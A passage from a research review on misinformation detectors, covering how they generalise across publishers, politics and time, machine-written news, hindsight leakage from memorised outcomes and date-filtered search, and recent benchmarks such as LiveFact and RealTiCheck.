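The political results are a problem for the wording view. If the wish to deceive leaves similar traces in a text whatever the subject, it should also do so whatever the writer's politics. Yet the detector lost 0.19 on unseen left-leaning publishers and 0.37 on unseen right-leaning ones. Some of this loss would occur with any new publisher. Subtracting the 0.10 lost in the publisher split leaves about 0.09 for the left and 0.27 for the right. The correction is rough because the publisher split held out small outlets,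 while the political splits held out outlets of every size.

A change in the share of unreliable articles probably explains part of the remaining loss. Verhoeven and colleagues describe the class proportions as roughly equal across splits, but their F1 and MCC scores suggest otherwise. If most errors are unreliable articles labeled reliable, as they report, the scores imply that when right-leaning publishers were held out, about 14% of the familiar articles were unreliable, compared with about 60% of the right-leaning test articles. A detector trained on data where unreliable articles are rare will tend not to label articles unreliable. By the same calculation, the study's detector classified fewer than half of the right-leaning articles correctly, so labeling every article unreliable would have been more accurate.

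The share also rose, from about 14% to 58%, in the other split with a large loss, which held out "questionable" sources. MCC doesn't correct for a badly placed threshold. Lowering the threshold to suit the new share would recover some of the loss, but the experiment doesn't show how much would remain.

Verhoeven and colleagues have another explanation for why "questionable" sources are harder to detect than conspiracy and pseudoscience sites. Many questionable sources deliberately imitate reliable outlets, while conspiracy and pseudoscience sites tend to write about different subjects. If so, a detector that relies only on wording does worst on the publishers that try hardest to imitate reliable outlets.

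### Which publishers the detector gets wrong

An average over articles mostly reflects the publishers with the most articles. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore calculated the detector's accuracy for each publisher and used a regression to estimate what affects it. The table gives the median accuracy that the regression predicts for each kind of publisher.

| Publisher | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
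| Reliable | 86% | 93% | 79% |
| "Questionable" | 46% | 46% | 31% |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience | 32% | 79% | 31% |
| Satire | 7% | – | 14% |

Right-leaning "questionable" sources were among the hardest to classify, even though the training data contained far more unreliable sources from the right than from the left or centre. Small publishers were also hard to classify. Each tenfold increase in a publisher's training articles multiplied the odds of a correct verdict by 1.91, so a publisher with 1,000 articles had about 3.6 times the odds of one with 10. (The paper gives 3.82, which doubles 1.91 instead of squaring it.) A platform that relied on such a detector would make more mistakes about small outlets than large ones, and an overall accuracy figure would not show this.

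Training on a wider range of publishers greatly helps a detector handle new ones. The team repeated the publisher split but kept only the most prolific publisher of each class in the training data. The detector still trained on hundreds of thousands of articles, but its average loss on new publishers rose from 0.1 to 0.5. The loss shrank again with two or three publishers per class. The ISOT dataset has the same weakness because Reuters is its only reliable source.

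Another experiment tested whether the detector has to memorise each publisher's label. The team trained it 15 times on the 2021 articles, leaving out each publisher in five of the runs, and compared its confidence in the correct label with and without that publisher in the training data. The difference was small for most publishers, so the detector could learn what it needed from similar ones. The exceptions were mainly large reliable outlets, including the BBC, CBS News and tabloids such as *The Sun*.

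On a smaller sample of 28,000 articles, language models with more knowledge did better than the trained DeBERTa, which had an MCC of 0.41. DeepSeek's reasoning model had 0.52 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 0.46. The models' written reasoning often mentioned the reputation of people and publishers quoted in an article, which is useful knowledge. But Verhoeven and colleagues warn that the models may already have known about the articles and events, so the scores probably overstate how well they generalise.

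### Publisher labels and the truth of an article

The main objection to misinfo-general is that its labels are based on publishers' reliability, while a misinformation detector is supposed to judge articles. Verhoeven and colleagues accept that unreliable publishers print accurate stories and that reliable ones sometimes print bad ones. They reply that they want to measure how much performance falls when the data shifts, not how accurate a detector is on any given article. They assume that a shift that hurts a detector of unreliable publishers will also hurt a detector of false articles.

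One study offers some evidence that labels assigned by publisher carry information about individual articles. Its researchers read 157 articles, chosen from across the publisher classes and political leanings, and judged 30 of them likely or almost certain to be non-credible. Of those 30, 26 came from "questionable" or conspiracy and pseudoscience sources. But the sample probably included many more than 26 articles from unreliable publishers, so most of what such publishers print may be acceptable when judged individually. A detector scored against publisher labels would be marked wrong for correctly judging one of those acceptable articles credible.

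This check supports the labels as a rough guide to publishers, but it doesn't test the assumption about shifts. That would take article-level labels for the same splits. The assumption is plausible for a new topic or publisher, where the difficulty is unfamiliar language. It is much less plausible for time and events, because new facts can make a claim true or false without changing anyone's reputation. The team applied ratings from October 2024 to articles from every year and acknowledges that its corpus can't represent labels that change.

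### Splitting rumours by date

Losses over time can be much larger on corpora that label individual posts. Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023), in *It's about Time*, compared random splits with chronological splits, which put the oldest 70% of posts in the training set and the newest 20% in the test set. In Twitter16 and Weibo, the rumours and the other posts came from entirely different periods, so a single cutoff date wouldn't work, and they instead sorted the posts under each label by date separately. The table gives BERT's macro-F1 with that method on all four corpora.

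| Corpus | Random split | Chronological split |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 87.9 | 52.8 |
| Twitter16 | 91.5 | 47.2 |
| PHEME | 84.8 | 75.7 |
| Weibo | 91.2 | 87.5 |

Near-copies explain little of BERT's drop in accuracy between Twitter15's random and chronological splits. In the random split, 35 of the 149 test posts differed from a training post by only a few words, and BERT classified all 35 correctly. It was also right about 102 of the other 114 (89%), compared with 57% on the chronological split. Most of the drop must therefore have another cause. The most likely one is that Twitter15 was labelled event by event, which lets a classifier use the event's name even when the rest of the post is worded differently.

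PHEME's posts are grouped into nine news events, so researchers can test the effect of new events separately from the effect of time. When Mu and colleagues trained BERT on eight events and tested it on the ninth, its average macro-F1 was 70.7, slightly below its score on the chronological split. New events alone can therefore explain the whole drop in the chronological test on PHEME. However, the dataset's labels separate rumours from other posts and don't record which rumours were false.

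Detectors can lose accuracy on posts older than their training data as well as on newer ones. *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (Mu, Song and colleagues, 2023) reports tests in both directions, training detectors on the oldest posts and testing them on the newest, then the reverse. On one Weibo corpus, BERT's accuracy fell from 92% to 89% on newer posts and to 81% on older ones. On a later Weibo corpus, it fell from 92% to 74% on newer posts but only to 90% on older ones. If detectors simply went out of date, the newer posts should be harder both times. The result seems to depend on which rumours fall at each end of the collection.

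Extra context did not prevent the drop in accuracy on later posts. Bi-GCN, which uses the network of replies to a post, was 84% accurate on Twitter15 when the data was split randomly but 42% accurate when it was tested on later posts. Guessing would be about 25% accurate. Mu and colleagues removed the original post from the detectors' input and found that the detectors had relied too heavily on it and made little use of the context.

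These results are compatible with misinfo-general, which showed no loss on Covid-19. Reliable and unreliable publishers both covered the pandemic, so the word "Covid" would not reveal the label. In Twitter15, the name of an event often does reveal the label, but a chronological split prevents detectors from using that shortcut. The larger losses on rumours therefore reflect both how much the random split overstated performance and how hard new events are.

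### When a machine writes the news

The newest articles in misinfo-general date from the end of 2022, so we can't use it to test what happens when language models write much of the news. According to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), nearly a quarter of what the British fact-checking charity checks is AI-generated. Much of this material is audio or visual. The 112 examples in Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, from January 2025 to March 2026, include videos, fabricated audio and altered images as well as false statements by chatbots.

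A change from human to machine authorship doesn't determine whether a text is true, since a news agency can use a language model to draft an accurate report. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 participants, who could not reliably distinguish news written by six language models from news written by people.

Detectors can learn to treat machine-written text as fake. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, trained detectors on real news written by people and fake news written by both people and ChatGPT. RoBERTa caught 99.9% of the machine-written fakes about celebrities but only 78% of the human-written ones. When ChatGPT paraphrased real articles, the detectors were much more likely to call them fake. No real article in the training data had been written or paraphrased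 by a language model, so machine-like wording was a reliable sign of a fake.

Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023), in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, found that a detector trained only on human-written news was almost as accurate on machine-written real and fake news as on the human-written kind. Detection got worse when the real and fake training articles contained different proportions of machine-written text. When half the real training articles were machine paraphrases and all the fakes were human-written, RoBERTa caught 80% of human-written fakes but only 20% of machine-written ones. When all the fakes were machine-written instead, it caught only 26% of the human-written ones.

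This is encouraging for the wording view, but ChatGPT wrote those fakes from the titles and summaries of human-written ones, so they may have kept the same sensational stories. Other evidence is mixed. *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection* (2025) cites studies in which methods designed for human-written fakes did significantly worse on machine-written ones. *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (Das and Dodge, 2025) tested 17 detectors on real and fake items that three language models had paraphrased. On Covid-19 posts, BERT's F1 fell from 0.93 to between 0.88 and 0.92, depending on the paraphraser. On LIAR, F1 scores did not change consistently, but most were below 0.26 even on the original statements, so they had little room to fall.

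How much of a story is false may affect detection more than who wrote it. For *Many Ways to Be Fake* (Wang, Koneru and colleagues, 2026), the researchers generated 6,798 fake articles, mostly with GPT-5 mini. Some are complete inventions, while others change a detail in a true story or put a true claim in a false context. Prompted language models that reason before answering caught nearly all the complete inventions but were much less reliable when only a small part of an article was false. The benchmark contains only fakes, so it doesn't measure how often these models reject true stories.

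## Memorised outcomes and later evidence in tests of language models

A language model may score well on old claims simply because it memorised their outcomes during training. Several teams have tried to measure how much this and other kinds of hindsight raise test scores.

Hindsight leakage occurs when information from after a claim was made reaches a detector during a test. It can come through the model's weights, if the pre-training text covered the outcome, or through retrieval, if a search returns pages written or updated after the claim.

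### A claim whose status changed

Facebook's treatment of the claim that Covid-19 came from a laboratory illustrates both routes. According to Rosen (2020), in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*, Facebook began removing posts that called the virus "man-made or manufactured" on 8 February 2021. It stopped on 26 May 2021, citing investigations into the virus's origin. (Lu and Setiawan, who use the same example, date the removals to April 2020, but Facebook only published the first version of its announcement then.)

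Suppose a test includes a post from 1 March 2021 claiming that COVID-19 is man-made. A fact-checker working that day could read only what was already public. A language model with a 2024 cutoff was probably trained on text about Facebook's reversal in May 2021. A model with an earlier cutoff could still get this information from a search that returned *Facebook will no longer remove claims that COVID-19 is man-made* (Morris, 2021).

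Facebook's own announcement is harder to identify as later evidence. It dates from April 2020, and its web address still contains "2020/04", but the page now opens with the May 2021 reversal. A program that dated pages by their addresses would accept it as evidence from before the post.

Hindsight can also lower a score. If the test labels the post "false", a model that knows about the reversal may answer that the claim is unproven, and the test will count that as an error. The origin is still unsettled. In June 2025 an expert group advising the World Health Organization (WHO) reported that it lacked much of the information it needed, and WHO's director-general said that "all hypotheses must remain on the table" (WHO, 2025). Most fact-checks are probably less likely to be overturned than this one, so later information usually makes the labelled answer easier to find.

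### When the evidence is the fact-check itself

The most obvious leak is a published fact-check of the claim being tested. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) argued in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* that the evidence in a realistic test must be sufficient to justify the verdict and must have existed before anyone checked the claim. Of the 16 corpora they surveyed, six contained no real misinformation, only false claims that people or programs had derived from other material. None of the other ten met both conditions.

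Glockner and colleagues examined one of the ten datasets, MultiFC, in detail. It pairs claims from 26 fact-checking organisations with evidence collected through Google. They searched the evidence for links to fact-checking sites and for phrases that reveal a verdict. About seven in ten of the 16,244 false or misleading claims had leaked evidence. They also read the evidence for 100 of the remaining claims and found leaks for 32 of them.

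To see whether detectors use these leaks, they trained BERT to predict PolitiFact's rating of a claim from snippets of the evidence, without showing it the claim. BERT learned to find verdicts that others had already reached. It was right 59% of the time when the evidence included a leak and 23% when it did not. Adding the claim to the input barely changed these figures (59% and 26%). On claims from Snopes, the evidence-only figures were 68% with a leak and 54% without.

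Blocking fact-checking sites doesn't fully keep their findings out of the evidence, because other sites repeat them. It can also leave too little evidence to check a claim. For example, PolitiFact rated false a claim that producing Covid-19 vaccines might mean killing 500,000 sharks. Before fact-checkers looked into it, nobody had reason to publish that vaccine production would not kill sharks. The fact-checkers refuted the claim by finding the false assumption behind it, that the vaccines used squalene, a substance harvested from sharks.

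Glockner and colleagues studied how fact-checkers had refuted 75 such claims. The fact-checkers relied on evidence that directly contradicted the claim in only 20 cases (27%). In 49, they first had to establish where the claim came from, for example a satirical article or a misread law. Systems in 2022 mostly searched for text that resembled the claim, so they could not trace it to its source. Current search agents can try to do this, so the finding is now weaker evidence of what software cannot do. It is still good evidence that direct refutations of new misinformation are often unavailable.

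### Hiding the names

Lu and Setiawan measured both routes on AVeriTeC, whose annotators were supposed to use only sources from before each claim. To test for memorised outcomes, they first took claims that the dataset labels supported or refuted and asked Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model whose training text covers 2020, whether each was true, without giving it any evidence. They then replaced dates and the names of people, places and organisations with placeholders and asked again. A model that has memorised an outcome should be less able to recall it without these details.

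The table gives the results for the 2,554 claims that contained something to hide. Of these, 819 were true and 1,735 false.

| Measure | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| True claims judged true | 42% | 13% |
| False claims judged false | 85% | 94% |
| Accuracy | 71.0% | 67.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

Overall accuracy obscures the change because gains on false claims partly offset losses on true ones. With the names hidden, Qwen3-14B correctly classified about 238 fewer true claims but about 158 more false ones. Its net loss was 80 correct answers out of 2,554 claims, or three percentage points. Without the names, it was no more accurate than a program that always answered "false", which would have scored 67.9%.

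One claim was that Russia had developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19. The model's probability that it was true fell from 1.00 to 0.00 when placeholders replaced "Russia" and "COVID-19". But the claim is also much harder for anyone to check without those names, so the drop could reflect the missing information as well as the model's inability to use what it had memorised.

To separate the effect of hiding names from that of memory, Lu and Setiawan ran the same test on GPT-2-XL. Its training text ends in December 2017, before 97.5% of the claims, so it had no memorised outcomes for nearly all of them. If hiding names simply made true claims look false, GPT-2-XL should also have rejected more of them. Instead, the share of true claims it judged true rose from 39% to 69% when names were hidden. Phi-4, whose training text covers 2020, behaved like Qwen3-14B, and its share fell from 28% to 4%.

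Lu and Setiawan conclude that most of Qwen3-14B's drop came from remembered outcomes. Their control, GPT-2-XL, is too weak to establish this. Its accuracy with the names shown was 60.6%, worse than always answering "false", so its behaviour is little evidence of how a capable model with no memory of 2020 would respond. Names also let a reader apply general knowledge. Someone who knew in 2019 that Russia has a long history of vaccine research could use that to judge the claim without knowing the outcome.

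They also found that hiding names lowered Qwen3-14B's confidence in true claims by 0.28 and in false claims by only 0.09. They take the difference as a sign of memory, since a general drift towards "false" would affect both kinds equally. But the model's confidence in the false claims was lower to begin with, so it had less room to fall. The share of claims the model accepted fell by 69% among the true ones and 59% among the false ones, a much smaller difference.

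The test does show that the model's ability to tell true claims from false ones depended heavily on names. With names shown, it accepted 42% of the true claims and 15% of the false ones, a gap of 27 points. Hiding the names reduced the gap to 7 points. Running the same test on claims from after Qwen3-14B's cutoff would be a better control. Replacing the names with others, as the LiveFact benchmark does, would at least keep the sentences readable.

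### Evidence from before and after the claim

Lu and Setiawan had to date AVeriTeC's evidence before they could study retrieval. The corpus records when an archive saved each page, but not when the page first appeared. They looked for a date in the page's web address, then in its metadata, and used the archive's date only if neither had one. Of 5,565 pieces of evidence, 2,232 had a date from the page or its address, and 419 of those (19%) were later than the claim. Another 2,252 had only the archive's date, and 1,081 had no date.

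An archived copy made before a claim proves that the page existed by then, but a page with only later copies could be older or newer than the claim. Lu and Setiawan therefore built a set of point-in-time evidence in which they kept a page only if they could date it to the day of the claim or earlier.

They then asked Qwen3-14B for verdicts on 2,513 claims, giving it up to five pieces of evidence that were most similar to each claim. Accuracy was 75.3% with no evidence, 78.2% with point-in-time evidence and 84.4% with evidence from any date. The table divides the claims by whether the team could find any earlier evidence. They calculated the gaps before rounding.

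| Claims | Number | Point-in-time evidence | Evidence of any date | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With datable earlier evidence | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% | 3.1 |
| Without it | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% | 9.0 |
| All | 2,513 | 78.2% | 84.4% | 6.3 |

For 54% of the claims, the point-in-time set was empty, so the model had some evidence in one condition and none in the other. The 9-point gap for these claims could come from later pages that revealed the outcome, or from earlier pages that nobody could date. Lu and Setiawan therefore regard only the 3.1-point gap for the other claims as possible hindsight in the strict sense. This gap is an upper bound, because the point-in-time set also lacked some undated earlier pages for those claims.

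The paper's introduction misleadingly treats the 3.1 points as part of the 6.3. The 3.1-point gap applies to only 46% of the claims, so it contributes about 1.4 points to the overall gap. The other 4.9 points come from claims with no datable earlier evidence, and the experiment can't show how much of that is hindsight.

Two other figures suggest that missing dates matter more than later evidence. Only 7.7% of the evidence the model read in the unrestricted test had a trustworthy date after the claim. The share was similar (5.8%) on QuanTemp++, a corpus of claims about numbers, but allowing evidence of any date raised accuracy there by just 0.05 points. The two datasets differed more in how much of the evidence passed the point-in-time rule, which was 91% on QuanTemp++ and 32% on AVeriTeC.

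Lu and Setiawan attribute the null result on QuanTemp++ to the small amount of later evidence, which left the two conditions nearly identical. For 70% of the claims, the model received the same evidence in both. Its macro-F1 was also about the same with no evidence, so it may have gained little from evidence of any date on that corpus.

The dating method has other weaknesses. Lu and Setiawan did not check a sample of the dates by hand. Posts on social media and pages behind paywalls often had no date, so the point-in-time set under-represents them. A page can also keep its original date after an update, as Facebook's announcement did. Later information would then count as point-in-time evidence, and the measured gap would be too small.

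### Limiting what a detector can store

Lu and Setiawan also tried to remove remembered outcomes from a detector. They kept Qwen3-14B frozen, extracted its internal representation of each claim and its evidence, and trained a small network to compress that representation before a classifier gave the verdict. To measure leakage, they tested how much the compressed representation helped predict a summary of later events, beyond what the evidence alone could predict.

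Representing each claim with fewer numbers worked better than adding a training penalty for leakage. Going from eight numbers to two lowered the leakage measure on AVeriTeC from 0.168 to 0.046 and macro-F1 from 0.607 to 0.577. With a single number, leakage was 0.029 and macro-F1 was 0.512.

The measure is imperfect because 41% of the summaries contained negations or words that hint at the verdict. Some of the measured "leakage" was therefore information about whether the claim was true, which a detector is supposed to have.

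### Date filters that let later pages through

Researchers who test a detector with live search usually set the search engine to return only pages from before the claim. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested how well this works using 393 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, about events whose outcomes were known by the time of the study. For each question, they collected about 100 pages with Google's date filter set to the day the question opened.

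The language model gpt-oss-120b rated each page from 0 (no relevant later information) to 4 (reveals the answer). On 134 pages that people also rated, its rating matched theirs 76% of the time, counting 0 and 1 as the same. For 71% of the questions, Google returned at least one page with major later information, and for 41% at least one page revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo's filter was worse, at 81% and 55%.

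The team describes four ways in which later information gets through:

- **Updated pages.** A database of North Korean missile tests, first published in 2017, included launches up to 2023.
- **Links to other articles.** A 2016 article had a box of related stories, one of which mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page marked as last updated in 2020 reported that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
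- **Missing events.** A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

A program that checked the date printed on each page would not catch all of these. Pages were more likely to contain later information when the cutoff was older, since they had had more time to change. About 46% of the pages returned for 2021 questions did, compared with 27% for 2025 questions.

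El Lahib and colleagues then measured how much the leaks improved forecasts. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome y, averaged over all questions:

Brier score = average of (p − y)².

The outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

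| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.244 |
| No relevant later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Major later information or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| The answer | 2.6 | 0.129 |

The improvement from 0.24 to about 0.10 is large, but the test was extreme. It used 93 questions from 2025, each chosen because at least one page revealed the answer. In the leaky conditions, the model read only leaky pages, whereas an ordinary search would mix them with dozens of others. The same model rated the pages and made the forecasts, so any misreadings could affect both.

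Forecasting also differs from detecting misinformation. A forecasting question is about something that hasn't happened when the question opens, so almost any page that settles it must have been published later. A factual claim is usually about something that either has or hasn't already happened, and earlier pages may be enough to settle it. The 41% figure therefore probably overstates how often date-filtered searches would reveal the answer to a factual claim, except when the filters let through the published fact-check. The filters fail in the same way whatever the task, and researchers have also relied on them in fact-checking tests.

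Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, compared leaks from memorised outcomes with leaks from search results in forecasting. They split each model's written explanation into individual statements, estimated how much each statement influenced the forecast, and calculated the share of that influence that came from later information. For 827 questions resolved after all three models' cutoffs, the share was at most 0.6% without search and between 16.7% and 18.5% with date-filtered search. The models could not have memorised the outcomes of these questions, so the leaks had to come from the retrieved pages.

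For 1,942 older questions, whose outcomes could be in the models' weights, the share was between 1.0% and 5.2% without search. Retrieval therefore appears to be the bigger problem, although the method can detect only what a model writes down. It would miss cases where a model remembered an outcome, raised its forecast accordingly and gave other reasons.

Zhang and colleagues also built a system that checks the date of every statement and discards those based on later information. On the 827 newer questions, the system reduced the share to between 2.7% and 4.2%.

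### Claims from after the cutoff

He and colleagues found that older knowledge can sometimes supply the evidence for claims from after a model's cutoff. They therefore gave six models web search and compared each model's scores on claims where it could produce that evidence from memory and claims where it could not.

All six models did worse on the claims they could not answer largely from memory. Macro-F1 fell from 61% to 50% for Gemini 3.0 Flash and from 58% to 53% for GPT-5.2, though the drop for GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. Gemini 3.0 Flash ranked first on the claims the models could answer largely from memory, but GPT-5.2 ranked first on the rest.

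Memory may not explain the whole difference. Claims that depend on widely known facts are also easier to research, so even a model that had not memorised those facts might do better on such claims. The two groups were similar in topic and style, according to He and colleagues. That makes some other explanations less likely, but it doesn't make ease of research a less likely one.

They also tested the models on 154 claims for which none of the six could supply enough evidence from memory. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 64%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best macro-F1, at 56%. Always answering "refuted" would have been more accurate than any of the models, at 68%, but its macro-F1 would have been only 27%. The models could distinguish the three labels to some extent. Developers have since released stronger models.

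### What a clean test requires

A clean test of a language model requires claims from after its training cutoff. Researchers have to keep collecting them because each new model has a later cutoff. Rothermel and colleagues add 1,000 claims to VeriTaS every quarter and advise that generally only the latest quarter allows reliable comparisons. Language models wrote about half the claims by correcting false ones, so these may differ slightly in style from what people post. Researchers should also report results separately for claims that a model can judge using knowledge from before its cutoff.

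Rothermel and colleagues require systems to exclude sources published after each claim, but that works only if the sources' publication dates are right. Pages without a reliable date should form a separate category, because dropping them, as Lu and Setiawan had to do, can make a detector look worse than it is, and keeping them can reveal the answer to the detector.

The pages should come from a frozen archive of copies saved before the outcome was known, because a saved copy can't gain a new paragraph or a link to a later story. El Lahib and colleagues recommend this but did not test it. They describe one system that searches live Google but returns only saved copies. Its developers acknowledge that this can still leak later information, because Google's ranking reflects what people find relevant today. So the search index would have to be frozen too.

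Lu and Setiawan wrote in October 2026 that no dataset yet combined dated evidence with claims from after a model's cutoff. Such a dataset may show that some claims had no good evidence against them when they first spread. A detector limited to evidence from that time could not reliably match later verdicts on these claims, however well it reasoned. The labels would need dates too, so that a test could reward the verdict the evidence supported at the time. A March 2021 claim that Covid-19 was man-made might then be labelled "not enough evidence", whatever investigators eventually find.

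## What happens on claims that are days or hours old

Several tests from 2026 examine whether evidence on a new claim exists in time, and whether detectors find and use it. Most involve claims or facts too recent for the models to have memorised.

### Evidence from before and after the headline

Lu and Setiawan found no dataset with claims newer than the models and evidence sorted by date, but Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) came close to building one in *LiveFact*. They collected stories from the "World" section of Google News every day in November 2025, which gave them 737 events. For each event they gathered three overlapping sets of evidence: everything published up to three days before the headline's date, up to that date, and up to three days after it.

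OpenAI's o4-mini then wrote 4,392 claims from the headlines and the evidence, about a third of them real, a third fake and a third "ambiguous". The ambiguous claims add an uncheckable detail to a true story. For example, one story in the February 2026 release of *LiveFact* is about a restored angel in a Rome church that resembled Italy's prime minister. The real claim is that someone painted over the angel after investigations began, a fake one is that the restorer has been arrested, and an ambiguous one is that the restorer meant the likeness as a political statement.

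The benchmark has two scoring modes, and the same verdict can be right in one and wrong in the other. Suppose Thursday's headline reports that a minister has resigned, and a detector has to judge the claim using only what was public on Monday. In classification mode the correct answer is "real", because the minister did resign. In inference mode it is "ambiguous", because the evidence available on Monday was not enough to decide.

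Xu and colleagues reviewed the claims themselves and judged that, of the 2,919 that turned out to be real or fake, a person could settle 24% from the earliest evidence, 96% from evidence up to the headline's date and over 99% three days later. Evidence was almost bound to arrive quickly in this benchmark, because o4-mini wrote the claims from existing news coverage. A rumour that no reporter had covered would never be included.

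### Which models hold back

The table gives accuracy in inference mode for some of the 18 models, with macro-F1 for the earliest evidence.

| Detector | Three days before | Headline date | Three days after | Macro-F1, three days before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "ambiguous" | 84% | 36% | 34% | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83% | 71% | 72% | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 76% | 77% | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 50% | 50% | 0.60 |
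| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 78% | 65% | 64% | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.1 | 68% | 79% | 81% | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-235B | 67% | 80% | 82% | 0.54 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62% | 79% | 82% | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 38% | 62% | 65% | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24% | 67% | 69% | 0.34 |

When given the earliest evidence, no model was as accurate as a program that always answers "ambiguous". GPT-5.2 had the highest macro-F1, which is a fairer measure than accuracy in this case.

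Llama 3.3 70B did worst of the models in the table. It gave a definite verdict on at least 72% of the ambiguous claims, which the evidence could not settle, even if all its correct answers were on those claims. For Qwen3-4B the figure is at least 55%. A platform that used either model in the first hours of a story would often publish verdicts without enough evidence to support them.

GPT-5.2 answered "ambiguous" for at least 77% of the claims that the early evidence could not settle. This looks like progress, since the AVeriTeC competition systems almost never got credit for "not enough evidence", but the task is easier. Much of the earliest evidence predates the event, so a model can often detect that none of it is relevant. The test is also unrealistic, because detailed claims about an event rarely circulate three days before it happens. Evidence from an hour after the event, when some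 reports exist but contradict one another, would make a harder and more realistic test. LiveFact works in whole days, however, because web pages seldom carry a reliable time.

The best model also depends on when the operator needs it. Qwen3-235B led on the headline date but was well behind GPT-5.2 on the earliest evidence. Llama 3.1 8B looks cautious in the first column, and Xu and colleagues class it as aware of uncertainty. But it was right only half the time once the evidence had arrived, so its caution may partly be a tendency to answer "ambiguous" regardless of the evidence.

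The team's overall ranking averages scores from both modes at all three dates, which rewards some guessing. In classification mode, a detector that used the earliest evidence perfectly, and answered "ambiguous" whenever that evidence was insufficient, would score only 49%. gpt-oss-120b scored 56%, so it must have got some claims right from their plausibility or wording, or by luck.

Xu and colleagues repeated the test on 4,222 claims from December 2025 with eight open-weight models. Qwen3-235B again had the best average, and Llama 3.3 70B again scored below 25% on the earliest evidence. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, is the newest model in either round. Stronger models have come out since, and they may be better at withholding a verdict.

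### How GPT-5.2 got false claims wrong

The evidence on the headline date was enough to show that 1,390 of the claims were false. GPT-5.2 labelled 1,157 of these fake (83%), 147 ambiguous and 3 real, and returned nothing for the other 83. Xu and colleagues attribute the empty replies to safety filters reacting to sensitive subjects. Their limit of 128 tokens (word pieces) on most models' answers may also have been a cause. gpt-oss-120b averaged 26% under that limit and 72% when they raised it to 1,024.

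A detector that almost never labels a false claim as real is useful, even if it often gives no firm verdict. But the figures cover only the false claims. GPT-5.2's overall accuracy on that date implies that it classified about 73% of the real and ambiguous claims correctly, and an operator would need to know how many of its errors on those claims were real claims labelled fake.

Some of the supposed errors are also doubtful. One claim was that a senior American diplomat had privately demanded that Israel free exactly 200 Palestinian prisoners. The label is "fake" because, according to the paper, the evidence explicitly rules out the demand. GPT-5.2 answered "ambiguous" because the coverage didn't clearly confirm the allegation. For copyright reasons, however, LiveFact's evidence consists only of headlines, outlet names and dates. Headlines could hardly prove that the diplomat never made this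 demand in private, so GPT-5.2's answer looks at least as reasonable as the label.

LiveFact uses only headlines, so later updates to the body of an article can't leak into the test. But this means it doesn't test whether a detector can find the decisive sentence in a long document. It doesn't test search either, since every model is given the evidence.

The claims are another weakness, because o4-mini wrote them under instructions that people who spread rumours don't follow. One way it was told to make claims ambiguous was to state a public figure's private motive as fact. Phrases such as "deliberately timed" and "intended to" may therefore reveal the label, as shortcuts do in older corpora.

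### Measuring whether a model has seen the answers

A monthly benchmark becomes less useful once developers train new models on its old claims. To detect this, Xu and colleagues had a language model replace the names in the claims and evidence with invented ones, so that "Trump" might become "Wannetta". Their contamination score is

contamination = (score with real names − score with invented names) × share of verdicts that change × 100.

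When the names changed, the average score of a version of Qwen3-30B deliberately trained on the benchmark's answers fell by 15.24 percentage points, and 33.99% of its verdicts changed. Its contamination score was therefore 0.1524 × 0.3399 × 100 = 5.18. For the original model, the reported figures are a fall of 4.90 points, 1.53% of verdicts changed and a contamination score of 0.08.

The 1.53% figure can't be right, because accuracy can change only if verdicts change, and the original model's accuracy in inference mode moved by 17 points on the earliest evidence. The accuracy figures imply that at least 8% of its verdicts changed on average across the dates and modes, which would give a contamination score of about 0.4 or more. The measure probably still separates the two versions, but less sharply than the paper reports.

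The 17-point change was an improvement, from 65% to 82%. The model was apparently more likely to answer "ambiguous" when the names were invented, perhaps because it had no background knowledge to guess from.

A low contamination score also doesn't prove that a model is uncontaminated. The version deliberately trained on the answers still scored 85% on the renamed claims with the latest evidence, compared with 71% for the original model. It had learned something from the answers that still helped after the names were changed, possibly how o4-mini words each kind of claim.

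### Professional checkers and claims under a day old

Unlike the models tested on LiveFact, Arya and colleagues' RealTiCheck has to find its own evidence. It searches for news and uses language models for narrow tasks on the results. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.81 on existing benchmarks.

Most of the gain from tuning came from discarding evidence. Keeping only mainstream news improved macro-F1 by 5.9%, keeping only documents relevant to the claim improved it by 14.7%, and doing both improved it by 19.1%. This fits the earlier finding that irrelevant passages can make a detector worse than no passages at all. But when a claim is very new, a filter for mainstream news may discard the only account of it, from a local website or an eyewitness.

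The evidence threshold also matters. Suppose the search leaves eight usable articles and three of them (37.5%) support the claim. RealTiCheck would mark the claim "supported" at a threshold of 25%, but not at 75% or under a majority vote. Arya and colleagues were surprised to find that majority voting often did worse than a well-chosen threshold. One plausible reason is that many articles about a new story mention the subject without addressing the exact claim, so true claims often fall short of a majority.

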